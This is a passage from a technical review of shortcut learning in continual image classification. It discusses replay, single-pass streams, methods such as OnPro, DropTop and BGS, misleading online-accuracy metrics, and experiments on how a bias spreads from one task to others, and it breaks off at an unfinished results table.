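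| Replay, 100 stored images | 50.1 | 51.0 |
| In sequence, keeping all past data | 49.9 | 72.6 |
| All tasks together from the start | 50.0 | 95.7 |

In the disjoint version, replay prevented almost all forgetting, with at least 99.6% accuracy on the old tasks, but the network still performed at chance when the cues were uninformative. Training on all three tasks together did no better, because the rule "blue, metal or large" solves all of them. This supports the explanation that a list of colours was enough to solve the tasks with coloured squares.

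The strict version is a stronger challenge to Lesort's view of replay. Mixed data do expose the cues there, since training on all tasks together gave 95.7%. The network that kept all past data had the same images by the third task but scored 23 points lower. It had already learned the earlier cues, and adding data didn't return it to an untrained state. This fits Qiu and colleagues' finding that neurons that learn a cue early tend to keep it. The order mattered much less for another model, which first predicts the objects' properties and then bases its answer on them. It scored 69.9% when it kept all past data and 70.8% when trained on all tasks together.

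Replay buffers are usually small in practice, which adds another problem. Lanzillotta and colleagues found that a small buffer is enough to keep old classes separable in a network's features, but that the output layer needs a much larger one. Many boundaries classify a few stored images correctly, but most of those boundaries are wrong for the rest of the class. Capitani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unbiased Continual Learning*, choose which images to store partly by how confident the model is about them, to limit the model's reliance on shortcuts.

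Replay can even introduce a new cue. Some systems save memory by generating images of old classes instead of storing real ones. Because only the old-class images are synthetic, a network can separate old classes from new ones without recognizing the objects. *Breaking the Synthetic-Real Domain Shortcut for Training-Free Generative Replay-based Class Incremental Learning* (2026) found that networks trained this way classified real images of old classes as new ones. Correcting the difference between synthetic and real features significantly improved accuracy.

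## Image streams seen only once: shortcut features and misleading scores

In single-pass experiments, the learner sees each image only once unless it stores the image in a small memory. A network can do well by relying on a cue in the images, such as the sky behind an aeroplane. It can also use the order of the labels, because consecutive images often belong to the same class.

### Why a single pass favours shortcuts

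A common test splits CIFAR-10 into five tasks, each with two classes and 10,000 training images. If the network sees each image once, in batches of ten, it gets 1,000 updates per task, compared with 100,000 over a hundred passes. Once the network can classify most images using a shortcut, the gradients shrink and it learns the core feature more slowly. Because of this effect, called gradient starvation, a task may end before the network has learned it.

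Wang, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Forgetting, Ignorance or Myopia*, tested the effect of the single pass alone. They mixed all the classes of CIFAR-100 at random, so there were no separate tasks to forget. A network without pretraining still stayed below 10% accuracy. Replay and other common additions raised this to as much as 20% but took more computing time. On CIFAR-10, a network without these additions did about as well when it spent the same time on extra updates.

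The problem is worse when each task has few classes. If a task contains only aeroplanes and cats, blue sky and green grass may be enough to tell them apart. When a later task adds birds and deer, blue sky no longer identifies an aeroplane, which makes it what Lesort calls a local spurious feature.

A small memory may not contain the images that would correct a shortcut. Suppose 90% of aeroplane photographs show sky. A memory of 100 images split evenly across ten classes holds ten aeroplanes, and the chance that all ten show sky is 35%. With 500 images, the chance that all fifty aeroplanes show sky is 0.5%.

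Experiments on rare classes suggest that scarce data encourages shortcuts, although they used ordinary training, not a stream. In *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition*, Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained one network on all of CIFAR-100 and another on a version in which some classes had few images. They compared heat maps of the image regions that contributed most to each network's answer. The maps were very similar for common classes but much less so for rare ones. Wan and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts such as the ocean behind a speedboat, but a network that has simply learned a class badly would also produce different maps.

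### Online prototypes

Wei, Ye and colleagues (2023), in *Online Prototype Learning for Online Continual Learning*, call shortcut learning the key limiting factor in this setting. Their evidence is mostly heat maps, which they made for some of the training images after training on the CIFAR-10 tasks. A network with simple replay classified these images correctly, but its maps highlighted the sky for both aeroplanes and birds. The network also lost more accuracy on aeroplanes than on cars when it began learning birds, which Wei and colleagues think is probably because aeroplanes and birds have similar backgrounds.

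Their method, OnPro, tries to make the network learn what the images of a class have in common. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, and the *online prototype* of a class is the average of these lists over the current batch. OnPro also computes a second prototype from altered copies of the same images, for example cropped, flipped or in greyscale. For class i, with prototype p_i and altered prototype p̂_i, the loss is

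−log [ exp(p_i·p̂_i/τ) / ( Σ_j exp(p_i·p̂_j/τ) + Σ_{j≠i} exp(p_i·p_j/τ) ) ]

The constant τ is set to 0.5. The loss is low when the two prototypes of each class are similar and those of different classes are far apart. With two classes, it is 1.10 if all the prototypes are identical and 0.04 if the prototypes of one class point in the opposite direction to those of the other. OnPro computes this loss separately for the new images and for those from memory.

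OnPro also uses the prototypes to choose images for replay. The closer the prototypes of two classes are, the more often it picks stored images from both and blends them into new training examples. On CIFAR-10, it selects a quarter of the replayed images this way and the rest at random.

This may not remove a background cue. With ten new images from two classes, a prototype averages about five images. If all five aeroplanes have sky behind them, the average includes the sky too, and cropping or flipping the images doesn't change that.

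The gains in accuracy are large, though. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 after all five tasks, in per cent, with 100 stored images.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Simple replay | 19.4 |
| OnPro without prototype loss and feedback | 46.4 |
| OnPro with prototype loss only | 52.0 |
| OnPro with feedback only | 53.1 |
| Complete OnPro | 57.8 |

The best competing method reached 47.5%. With 500 stored images, OnPro's lead over that method shrank to 2.5 points.

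Most of the improvement over simple replay comes from parts of the system that don't use online prototypes, such as a loss that compares individual images. Simple replay's 19.4% is also about what a network would score if it recognized only the two newest classes, so a strong bias towards recent classes could produce this score without any reliance on backgrounds. OnPro trains its final classifier only on images from memory, which should reduce that bias.

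OnPro's advantage also depends on the setting. Wang and colleagues compared it with simple replay on pretrained networks that could use their memory only once every 100 steps. Accuracy averaged over the CIFAR-10 stream was 81.1% with OnPro and 82.6% with simple replay.

### DropTop

Kim, Park and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Shortcut Debiasing for Online Continual Learning*, try to suppress shortcuts directly. Their method, DropTop, assumes that the features a network responds to most strongly are likely to be shortcuts, since networks prefer simple cues. During training, it hides some of these features:

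- It enlarges the feature map of the last layer to the size of the first layer's map and multiplies the two. The last layer indicates what matters for the answer, and the first layer gives more precise outlines.
- It averages the result over all channels, which gives one attention value for each position in the image.
- It sets the first layer's features to zero at the κ% of positions with the highest values.

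DropTop adjusts κ separately for each class. Every three updates, it switches between a slightly lower and a slightly higher value, and it records how much each reduces the loss on stored images of that class. If a statistical test shows that one direction works better, DropTop moves κ that way. It always drops 5% of the positions in total, choosing at random the ones κ doesn't cover.

Both of DropTop's assumptions have problems. The strongest response may be to the object itself rather than to a shortcut. DropTop also sets κ using the loss on stored images, which come from the same stream as the new ones. If all the stored aeroplanes have sky behind them, using the sky lowers that loss, so the adjustment could protect a shortcut that works throughout the stream.

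Kim and colleagues added DropTop to five replay methods and tested them on five datasets. Two of these contain altered photographs from ImageNet-9, a collection with broad classes such as dogs and vehicles. One has the backgrounds removed, and the other has changed textures. The networks trained only on the unaltered photographs. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over the five methods.

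| Test images | Without DropTop | With DropTop |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 24.8 | 26.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.6 | 55.1 |
| ImageNet-9 | 41.9 | 43.8 |
| ImageNet-9, no backgrounds | 32.6 | 34.7 |
| ImageNet-9, changed textures | 36.0 | 37.7 |

DropTop, which uses attention to choose which positions to hide, raised average accuracy on the first three datasets from 39.8% to 41.7%. Hiding the same share of positions at random raised it to only 39.9%.

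### Did these methods reduce reliance on a known cue?

Wei and colleagues infer shortcuts from heat maps and accuracy. A heat map can show that a network responds to the sky, but not how many of its predictions would change if the sky were removed. Kim and colleagues test for shortcuts more directly by removing a specific cue, the background.

Networks that rely less on backgrounds should lose less accuracy when the backgrounds are removed, but DropTop only reduced the average loss from 9.4 to 9.1 points. With changed textures, the loss rose from 5.9 to 6.1 points. Accuracy improved by about the same amount on the original images, those without backgrounds and those with changed textures, which looks more like a general improvement than reduced reliance on shortcuts. The evidence that DropTop reduces this reliance is somewhat better for DualPrompt, one of two pretrained systems in a separate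 test. Adding DropTop to it cut the loss from 5.3 to 4.0 points without backgrounds and from 9.8 to 7.6 with changed textures.

Kim and colleagues also added an artificial cue to show that shortcuts do harm. They gave each handwritten digit its own colour and trained a network with simple replay first on 0 and 1, then on 2 and 3. The network learned the second task more slowly and forgot the first faster than a network trained on ordinary digits. The experiment didn't test whether DropTop helps.

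In another experiment, networks were trained on images that showed only backgrounds or only objects. The networks trained on objects were more accurate than those trained on backgrounds, by 2.5 points in the online setting and 0.7 points in standard training. This suggests that backgrounds are less useful when tasks arrive one after another. It doesn't show which of the two a network would rely on if the images contained both.

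Later work hasn't settled the matter. Gu and Shi measured how much networks relied on a known image patch by covering it, but they trained the networks for up to 50 passes over the data rather than one.

### Model myopia

Wang and colleagues use the term *model myopia* for a network's tendency to learn only the few features that separate the classes of the current task. They trained a pretrained network on CIFAR-10, two classes at a time. Precision for cars fell from 0.95 to almost 0 during the last task, which introduced trucks, as the network began to classify cars as trucks. Wang and colleagues argue that forgetting should be gradual, so such a sudden change must have another cause. Features that separated cars from earlier classes, such as shape and typical backgrounds, may never have been able to separate cars from trucks.

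They also found that the output-layer weights for old classes became more concentrated on a few features as new tasks arrived. They measured this by dividing the average size of a class's weights by the size of the largest. With four weights, the result is 1 if all are equally large and 0.25 if three are zero.

Their method, NsCE, discourages such concentration and pushes the classes apart. It also looks for pairs of classes that the network often confuses and trains on stored images of each pair with a separate loss. The table shows average per cent accuracy over the stream when the network can use its memory only once every 100 steps.

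| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple replay | 82.6 | 61.3 |
| With less concentrated weights | 84.5 | 64.5 |
| With less concentrated weights and separated classes | 86.2 | 66.1 |
| With replay of confused pairs only | 87.2 | 71.9 |
| Complete NsCE | 89.9 | 74.1 |

Replaying confused pairs helped most, which is equally consistent with features that were too narrow and with task confusion (missing comparisons between classes). A nearest-mean classifier confused old and new classes less than the ordinary output layer did, so at least part of the problem was in the output layer. Forgetting could also explain the sudden drop, because the answer changes from "car" to "truck" as soon as the score for "truck" is higher, even if both scores change slowly.

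### Copying the last label

The usual score for a learner on a stream is *online accuracy*, the share of its predictions so far that were correct. The learner predicts the answer for each new sample or batch, then sees the correct answer and trains on it.

Suppose a stream contains images of cars and bikes, and each label is the same as the previous one 90% of the time. A program that always predicts the previous label scores 90% without using the images. A network that recognizes the vehicles with 85% accuracy scores lower, even though only the network has learned anything about them.

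This problem is older than deep continual learning. Žliobaitė (2013), in *How good is the Electricity benchmark for evaluating concept drift adaptation*, examined a popular dataset of half-hourly records from Australia, covering two years. The task is to predict whether the price of electricity will rise or fall. Copying the last label gives 85% accuracy, compared with the 51% it would give if the labels were independent. Only two of the eleven learning algorithms Žliobaitė tested did better than copying.

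Žliobaitė also considered a program that ignores the inputs and always predicts the most common label since its last restart. Without restarts, it is right 58% of the time. Restarting at random moments raises its accuracy, and restarting after every sample raises it to 85%, because the program then repeats the last label. An algorithm meant to detect changes in the data could therefore score well by raising many false alarms.

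*Rapid Adaptation in Online Continual Learning* (Hammoud, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) found the same weakness in two large, chronologically ordered image streams. CGLM consists of photographs of 10,788 landmarks, and CLOC contains 39 million photographs that the learner has to assign to one of 713 regions. The paper's *blind classifier* ignores the images and predicts the most common label among the last few samples. It scored 50% on CGLM using only the last label and 17% on CLOC using the last ten, compared with 0.01% and 2% respectively for random guessing. Neighbouring labels presumably match because people often upload several photographs of the same place.

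A neural network can exploit this without receiving the previous label as an input. If it trains hard on the latest images, its output layer starts to favour their classes. Hammoud and colleagues built OverAdapt, a network that does this on purpose. It keeps its pretrained features fixed and trains only the last layer, always on the most recent images. The table compares it with two networks that train all their layers. "Retention" is accuracy at the end of training on test images from the whole stream, and all figures are in per cent.

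| Training | CGLM, online | CGLM, retention | CLOC, online | CLOC, retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last layer, latest images (OverAdapt) | 82 | 5 | 27 | 1 |
| All layers, latest images | 78 | 7 | 24 | 1 |
| All layers, random past images | 34 | 42 | 14 | 18 |

OverAdapt beat the best published method on CGLM by more than 30 points of online accuracy, even though it had forgotten nearly everything by the end.

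### Near-future accuracy

Hammoud and colleagues propose *near-future accuracy*, which tests the learner on slightly later samples. After training on sample t, the learner predicts the label of sample t + 1 + S instead of sample t + 1.

In the stream of cars and bikes, the chance that two labels n steps apart agree is

½(1 + 0.8^n)

This is 90% for n = 1, 66% for n = 5 and 51% for n = 20. With a delay of 19 samples, copying is therefore hardly better than guessing, while the network that recognizes vehicles is still right 85% of the time.

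Hammoud and colleagues increased the delay S until the blind classifier did no better than random guessing. They used the shortest such delay because the world may change during a longer one. This delay was 256 images (4 batches) for CGLM and 16,384 images (128 batches) for CLOC.

This reversed the ranking. The networks trained on the latest images lost about 70 points on CGLM. The networks trained on random past images scored about the same as before, which put them far ahead. Among published methods with enough computing time, the best was one originally designed for ordinary continual learning, which scored 38% on CGLM and 16% on CLOC. Hammoud and colleagues conclude that retaining old knowledge helps a network with new images, and that the apparent conflict between adaptation and retention came partly from the metric. The survey *Recent Advances of Foundation Language Models-based Continual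 Learning* (2024) lists the new measure among the metrics for online continual learning.

Recent data can still be useful after the delay. Hammoud and colleagues also tested batches made up of half the latest images and half random past ones. On CLOC, these mixed batches gave clearly better near-future accuracy than random past images alone, but much worse retention. On CGLM, near-future accuracy was about the same, and retention was again worse.

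They also point out that the delay removes the correlation between labels but not between images, and that it is unclear whether the measure captures rapid adaptation. A network that recognizes aeroplanes by the sky would pass the test if aeroplanes still have sky behind them 256 images later. A delay can also be unfair to a learner that adapts well. If conditions change every 100 images, a test 256 images later takes place under different conditions from those the learner had just adapted to.

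### When label order is useful

Whether the order of labels is a shortcut depends on how people will use the system. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) points out that samples can depend on each other even when the underlying rules never change. This dependence is useful in forecasting. If the latest rise in the price of electricity is available before the next prediction, the learner should use it. Likewise, the learner on the ring of black and white states was right to expect the colour it had just seen. *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2026) builds streams from weather, air quality and power data in which the labels depend on how a measurement has changed since the previous one, so a learner has to use the past to do well.

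The order of images in a stream is misleading if it will be different in use or if the correct labels arrive too late. For example, someone who photographs a landmark and asks for its name hasn't just labeled another photograph of it, so a system that relied on recent labels would fail for this person.

Sometimes the order of the examples is an accident of how someone prepared the data. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) describes a dataset of poker hands. Predicting that each hand has the same label as the previous one is right 43% of the time in the original version, as expected for independent labels, but 75% of the time in a version distributed with popular stream-learning software. Poker hands have no natural order, so a learner can score higher on this version by exploiting the order without getting better at classifying hands.

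Even in forecasting, a score means little without the score for copying. One measure, *Kappa-Temporal*, builds in this comparison:

κ = (a − a_copy) / (1 − a_copy)

where a is the learner's accuracy and a_copy the accuracy of copying the last label. The best algorithm in Žliobaitė's tests on the electricity data had an accuracy of 88.6%, which gives κ = 0.22. An algorithm with 81.2% gets −0.28, so it would have done better to ignore its inputs and repeat the last answer.

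Such comparisons still matter for recent methods. In *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) tested decision trees on 24 data streams and included copying as a baseline. Trees that repeatedly retrained on stored data usually did better than trees that updated with every sample. The trees that updated with every sample were clearly ahead on only a few streams, including the electricity data. Gower-Winter and Krempl note that these streams tend to have strongly correlated labels or a long history as benchmarks. The test also favored the trees that updated with every sample, because they saw each correct label immediately while the others retrained only once every 50 samples.

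## Experiments on how a shortcut spreads from one task to others

A network that learns to rely on a cue in one task can also rely on it in other tasks, even when their data gives it no reason to. Researchers call this *bias transfer*. Lee, Jung and Moon (2024), in *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, illustrate it with a network that sorts photographs of faces into young and old. In one task, most of the young people are women and most of the old people are men. After learning this task, the network may classify young men as old in the next task, even if that task's photographs are balanced (*forward transfer*). It may also start making this mistake on an earlier task it used to do well on (*backward transfer*).

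In Lesort's experiments with coloured squares, every task had its own cue. Lee and colleagues instead put a cue in one task and measured its effect on another task where the cue carried no information. They didn't study tasks in which the cue reverses.

### Three datasets with adjustable bias

Lee and colleagues call a task biased if its training data contain a spurious correlation. They built one dataset for each of the three types of incremental learning.

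| Dataset | What the network has to tell apart | Cue | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split CIFAR-100S | Ten classes of object in each of ten tasks | Colour or greyscale | Task-incremental |
| CelebA | Young and old faces | Gender | Domain-incremental |
| Split ImageNet-100C | Ten new classes of object in each of ten tasks | Visual noise | Class-incremental |

In the first dataset, five of the classes in each task appear mostly in colour and the other five mostly in greyscale, so this cue narrows ten possible answers to five but can't identify a class by itself. The seven bias levels run from level 0, where half of each class's images are in greyscale, to level 6, where 99% are in the class's more common format. The second dataset, of face photographs, has the same seven levels for gender, and another attribute, such as whether the person is smiling, divides the photographs into tasks. In the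 third dataset, Lee and colleagues added noise to many images of one class and to only 1% of the images of the others.

### How to measure the spread

Their main measure is the *bias-flipped misclassification rate* (BMR), the percentage of a network's initially correct classifications that become wrong when only the cue in the test image is changed. If a network recognizes 80 out of 100 colour photographs, but only 60 of those 80 when they are converted to greyscale, its BMR is 20/80, or 25%.

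A network can have a fairly high BMR without having learned a shortcut. Converting an image to greyscale removes colour information that helps identify some objects, such as oranges, and a network that is unsure of its answers may change them after any alteration to the image. After plain fine-tuning on two tasks, the BMR on the second was 10.72% even when neither task was biased. Lee and colleagues therefore trained each network twice on the same tasks, changing only the bias level of one task, and used the difference in BMR on another task to measure bias transfer.

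Turning a photograph of a woman into one of a man is harder, so for faces they used the *difference of classwise accuracy* (DCA), the gap in accuracy between men and women within each class, averaged over the classes. If a network correctly classifies the age of 90% of young women, 60% of young men, 70% of old women and 90% of old men, its DCA is (30 + 20)/2 = 25 percentage points. DCA is less direct because it compares photographs of different people, which may also differ in other ways.

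Lee and colleagues also measured how far each network retained old knowledge at the expense of new, using F − I. F is the average drop in accuracy on earlier tasks from its best value, and I is how far accuracy on each task, just after training on it, falls below that of plain fine-tuning. A network that retains old tasks but learns new ones badly has a low F − I. Most continual learning methods have a setting that shifts this balance, such as the strength of the penalty in EWC or the size of the memory in replay. The researchers ran each method with many settings and rescaled each method's F − I values separately to run from 0 to 100%. So 50% doesn't mean the same degree of stability for EWC as for replay, but values can be compared within one method.

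### Two tasks in a row

To test forward transfer, Lee and colleagues set the first task to bias level 0 or 6 and kept the second at 0. With plain fine-tuning on the colour and greyscale photographs, the first task's bias had a small effect on the second. The BMR on the second task was 11.53% after a strongly biased first task, compared with 10.72% after an unbiased one.

The gap was larger with methods that protect old knowledge (EWC, replay, *learning without forgetting* and PackNet), and it mostly grew as their settings favoured stability more. Learning without forgetting keeps the network's outputs for old tasks close to what they were before the new task. PackNet reserves a separate set of weights for each task and freezes them afterwards. Accuracy on the second task was similar after biased and unbiased first tasks, at least for the two object datasets, so the gap isn't just due to poor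 learning of the second task.

To test backward transfer, they kept the first task unbiased and varied the bias in the second. This time plain fine-tuning had the largest gap, and the gap grew as the settings favoured plasticity more. PackNet can't have backward transfer because its predictions on the first task don't change when it learns the second.

A simple explanation fits both results. If a network preserves features that respond to colour, they remain available for the next task. If training on a new task can freely change the network's features, those that the first task depends on can become sensitive to colour. Changing the balance between stability and plasticity therefore reduces the shortcut's transfer in one direction and tends to increase it in the other.

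Lee and colleagues found some support for this in the networks' internal representations. They used centered kernel alignment, a similarity measure, to compare a network's representations of colour and greyscale images from the second task. The representations were less alike when the first task had been more biased and when EWC protected it more strongly. For backward transfer, the representations of the first task's images were less alike when protection was weaker and when the second task was more biased.

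Forward transfer also occurred when the first task was only mildly biased. An earlier version of the study, *Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (2023), found that transfer in both directions was stronger when the receiving task already contained some of the same bias.

### Exceptions with faces and watermarks

In one of the earlier version's two exceptions, a network trained on faces with plain fine-tuning was about equally biased on the second task whether or not the first had been biased. Lee and colleagues conclude that a network may forget some kinds of bias more easily than others. The gender cue carried over when they used methods that protect old knowledge, so this exception fits the general pattern.

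The other exception concerned backward transfer on ImageNet, where the cue was a watermark. Many ImageNet photographs of cartons have a watermark, and networks trained on them tend to label watermarked images "carton". Lee and colleagues trained networks with replay on two tasks, with or without cartons in the second, and then added watermarks to test images from the first. The table shows the wrong answers as a percentage of the images that the network had classified correctly before.

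| Answer after adding the watermark | Cartons in second task | No cartons |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong class from the first task | 2.06 | 1.38 |
| "Carton" | 5.69 | – |
| Other class from the second task | 21.61 | 28.06 |
| Total (BMR) | 29.36 | 29.44 |

The totals are almost identical, so by the BMR there was no backward transfer. But the network answered "carton" more than twice as often as it gave each of the other nine new classes on average (2.4%). Lee and colleagues interpret this as backward transfer that the total doesn't show. In class-incremental learning, networks tend to favour the newest classes, so almost any disturbance can make them misclassify an old image as one of those classes. Learning about cartons changed which wrong answer the network gave, but not how often it was wrong.

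The totals showed forward transfer. The BMR on the second task was 16.28% when the first task included cartons and 13.78% when it did not. With cartons in the first task, the model's prediction changed to "carton" for 4.02% of the images.

The 2024 version used noise instead of watermarks and did find backward transfer. That comparison could not include plain fine-tuning, because the network assigned every image from the first task to a class from the second, and the BMR is undefined when there are no correct answers.

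### Ten tasks and several cues

A shortcut can also survive a long series of unbiased tasks. Lee and colleagues trained networks on ten tasks from the CIFAR dataset and made only the first one biased. After training, the BMR on the tenth task was mostly higher than in a run without bias, and the difference was largest when the settings favoured stability. In the opposite test, a biased tenth task increased the BMR on the first task, mostly when the settings favoured plasticity. Accuracy was again about the same with and without the bias.

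Nine unbiased tasks may still have an effect. Colour doesn't help in an unbiased task, but keeping features that respond to it may do little harm, and the network can then learn the new classes partly through those features. Something similar may have happened in the experiment by Busch and colleagues, where keeping every past image didn't make up for having learned the cues one after another.

When several tasks share a cue, its influence adds up. Lee and colleagues trained networks on five tasks using learning without forgetting, and varied how many of the first four had a bias level of 4, from none to all four. The last task was always unbiased, but its BMR rose with the number of biased tasks before it, and rose more when the settings favoured stability. In the earlier version, however, one or two biased tasks had little effect at the most stable settings. They suggest that a network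 with so little plasticity hardly learns a cue that first appears in the middle of the sequence.

Different cues can also accumulate. In a sequence of three tasks with faces, age was linked to gender in the first task and to smiling in the second. Networks trained on this sequence were in most cases more biased on the unbiased third task, with respect to both attributes, than networks trained without these links. For EWC and learning without forgetting, the smiling cue carried over most strongly at intermediate settings, because a network has to be plastic enough to learn the cue in the second task and stable enough to keep it in the third.

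### The Einstellung Rigidity Index

These experiments compare a continual learner with another continual learner that saw less biased data. Gu and Shi compare it with a network trained from scratch on the latest task only. Their *Einstellung Rigidity Index* is named after an effect in psychology, in which a familiar way of solving problems keeps people from finding a better one. It consists of three measures, all taken on classes that contain a suspected cue:

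- *Adaptation delay* is the number of passes through the new data that the continual learner needs to reach a certain accuracy, minus the number that the network trained from scratch needs. The standard threshold is 60%.
- *Performance deficit* is the final accuracy of the network trained from scratch minus that of the continual learner.
- *Relative suboptimal feature reliance* compares how much accuracy each network loses when a black square covers the cue. It is the continual learner's loss minus the other network's loss.

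If a continual learner adapts much faster, ends up at least as accurate, and loses more accuracy when the cue disappears, it probably learned quickly because it relied on the cue.

Gu and Shi tried this with the magenta patch described earlier, a 4-by-4-pixel square in the top left corner. The table shows their results for the two groups of images that had the patch. Accuracies are in per cent, and the last two columns are in percentage points.

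| Training | Accuracy with patch | Accuracy with patch covered | Performance deficit | Relative reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | 62.8 | 60.8 | – | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 60.0 | 69.5 | 2.8 | −11.5 |
| EWC | 60.6 | 69.1 | 2.2 | −10.5 |
| DER++ | 60.1 | 67.6 | 2.7 | −9.5 |
| GPM | 60.2 | 69.4 | 2.6 | −11.2 |
| DGR | 38.1 | 50.2 | 24.7 | −14.1 |

DER++ is a form of replay, GPM restricts updates to directions that matter little for old tasks, and DGR replays artificial images instead of stored ones.

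The patch hurt every continual learner. Plain fine-tuning, for example, gained 9.5 points when the black square covered the patch. The network trained from scratch lost 2 points, which is small compared with the variation between runs. The continual learners' gains are the opposite of the warning sign, and they are puzzling because every training image from these groups had the patch and none had a black square. Gu and Shi suggest that earlier training and protection against forgetting led the networks to use more meaningful features. Protection can't be the main reason, since plain fine-tuning, which has none, had almost the same result as EWC.

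The paper mentioned earlier contradicts itself on the sign of the performance deficit. The abstract and the table give a positive deficit, so the continual learners did slightly worse than the network trained from scratch. But part of the results section gives an average of −11 points for the continual learners other than DGR, which would mean they did better. The accuracies in the table support the positive sign, since 62.8 minus 60.0 is 2.8.

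The adaptation delay is also hard to interpret. Most of the continual learners reached the 60% threshold sooner than the network trained from scratch, but their final accuracy was only about 60%, so small fluctuations could determine whether they reached it. They were usually faster at lower thresholds too. Their speed could come from ordinary transfer of useful features from the first phase.

If the patch were also present in the first phase, the index could measure whether a network carries an old shortcut into a new task. For now, the experiments by Lee and colleagues are much better evidence on this question.

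### Retraining the last layer on balanced data

In the earlier version of their study, Lee and colleagues tried to remove a shortcut after a network had learned it. They trained the network on an unbiased task and then on a biased one, and then retrained it with GroupDRO, one of the methods Lesort had tried. The network became less biased on the second task but lost much of its accuracy on the first. A remedy for continual learners therefore also has to prevent forgetting.

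Their own remedy is *group-class balanced greedy sampling* (BGS). A group is a value of the cue, such as colour or greyscale. While the network learns with any continual learning method, BGS fills a memory with equal numbers of images for every combination of class and group. When the memory is full, a new image from an underrepresented combination replaces one from the largest combination. After the last task, BGS retrains only the last layer of the network on this memory. Whether an image is in colour no longer indicates its class there, so retraining should make the last layer give that cue less weight.

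With 100 classes and two groups, a memory of 2,000 images has room for ten images from each group in each class. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, so a class at bias level 6 has only about five images from the rarer group, and the memory can't be fully balanced. In the main test, each of the ten tasks had a randomly chosen level of bias. The table shows the 2024 version's results as percentages, averaged over the ten tasks, with a memory of 2,000 images for BGS and replay.

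| Method | Accuracy | Accuracy with BGS | BMR | BMR with BGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 20.5 | 30.2 | 52.9 | 37.4 |
| EWC | 41.1 | 49.8 | 46.2 | 31.9 |
| Learning without forgetting | 67.8 | 70.8 | 28.3 | 18.0 |
| Replay | 67.9 | 66.3 | 25.6 | 18.1 |
| PackNet | 55.0 | 55.1 | 33.8 | 29.2 |

In the earlier version, the BMR for learning without forgetting fell similarly, from 28.0% to 16.8%. In the 2024 version, combining GroupDRO with learning without forgetting reduced the BMR only to 26.1% and lowered accuracy.

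Part of this improvement probably comes from added memory rather than from balance. Plain fine-tuning, EWC and learning without forgetting store no images by themselves, so BGS gives them a memory. This can repair forgetting in the last layer, and a network that recognizes old classes more reliably should also change its answers less often. Replay is a fairer comparison because its memory is the same size with and without BGS. Adding BGS lowered replay's BMR by 7.5 points and its accuracy by 1.6 points.

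iCaRL, a method that uses stored images to classify new ones, improved the most on ImageNet with noise. With a memory of 2,000 images, its BMR fell from 34.6% to 12.9% and its accuracy rose from 36.8% to 41.8%.

BGS was less clearly better than GroupDRO when the networks had to recognize blond hair in images of faces. With learning without forgetting and a memory of 320 images, BGS reduced the DCA from 29.4 to 23.1 points, and GroupDRO reduced it to 23.7. With a memory of 160 images, BGS reduced it only to 25.5. With EWC and 320 images, the reduction was larger, from 28.4 to 16.7 points, but accuracy fell from 95.0% to 89.7%.

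BGS requires a group label for each image, so someone has to know the cue in advance and record it. In the earlier version, Lee and colleagues couldn't test BGS on the watermarks because the training images had no watermark labels. Balancing the memory is also hard when a task has several cues or a cue that varies continuously. Lee and colleagues add that the features below the last layer may remain biased, so the last layer would probably need retraining after every further task.

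### Balancing a memory without group labels

*Learning without Shortcuts*, a method by Capitani and colleagues, uses the model's confidence in each example to balance the stored images in each class, and therefore how much different images contribute during replay. It doesn't need group labels.

A model that relies on colour is confident about red cars and wrong or unsure about white ones, so its confidence can reveal the cue. If 950 cars are red and 50 are white, a memory of 20 cars chosen at random contains one white car on average. If the learner instead picks ten cars from those it is most confident about and ten from the rest, and most of the second ten are white, the memory could contain almost as many white cars as red ones, even without colour labels.

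Capitani and colleagues report that their method is resilient to spurious correlations. Its success should depend on how well confidence separates counterexamples to the shortcut from other examples. Blurred photographs and wrong labels also lead to low confidence, and storing too many of them would waste memory or even harm the model. Confidence would probably also work badly in the staircase task of Qiu and colleagues, where a network's errors were a poor indicator of which examples were counterexamples.

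### Learning what several domains have in common

A third approach tries to prevent shortcuts during training by favouring features that behave similarly in all the domains seen so far. A domain is a data source with its own conditions, such as a hospital. IRM does something similar with all domains available at once. *Continual Learning of Domain-Invariant Representations* (Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and Feuerriegel, 2026) adapts five related methods to domains that arrive one after another.

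The learner stores some images from every domain, together with the domain's label. Each update uses a batch from the present domain and one from each stored domain, and minimizes

L = L_replay + λP + βA

L_replay is the ordinary loss on all these batches. P is a penalty on differences between the domains, and the five methods differ mainly in what they compare. One, based on V-REx, compares the average loss in each domain. On the coloured digits from the earlier benchmark, a rule based only on colour has an average loss of 0.51 where colour is 80% reliable and 0.34 where it is 90% reliable. A rule based on the digit has the same loss in both, so its penalty is lower. Another method, based on CORAL, compares the averages and covariances of the network's internal features.

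The last term, A, keeps these statistics for each old domain close to the values recorded when the network finished learning that domain. Since P pulls the statistics of all domains together and A keeps the old ones nearly fixed, most of the change has to occur in the new domain's statistics.

P and A can be zero together only if the old domains already matched each other at the time. Still, in a test on two datasets, removing A lowered the average accuracy of four of the five methods by up to 5.8 points. The fifth method did 8.3 points better without it.

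The stored images were essential. Janetzky and colleagues also tried simpler versions that kept only a statistical summary of each old domain and compared the current domain with it. The best of these averaged 53.6% on unseen domains, only slightly above the 50.4% of plain fine-tuning.

### Results on unseen domains

After the last training domain, the network was tested on a domain it had never seen. For example, it learned handwritten digits rotated by 0, 15, 30 and 45 degrees and was then tested on digits rotated by 75 degrees. In a medical dataset, it learned to detect tumours in tissue images from four hospitals and was tested on images from a fifth. The other four datasets were two collections of distorted photographs, maps of defects on silicon wafers, and measurements for predicting the type of forest in different wilderness areas.

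Janetzky and colleagues chose all settings using the training domains only, which is stricter than tuning on the test environment. The table shows percentage accuracy on the unseen domain. The average covers all six datasets, with F1 used instead of accuracy for the wafers. ER-ACE, a form of replay, was the best of the existing methods.

| Method | Average | Digits | Tumours | Forests |
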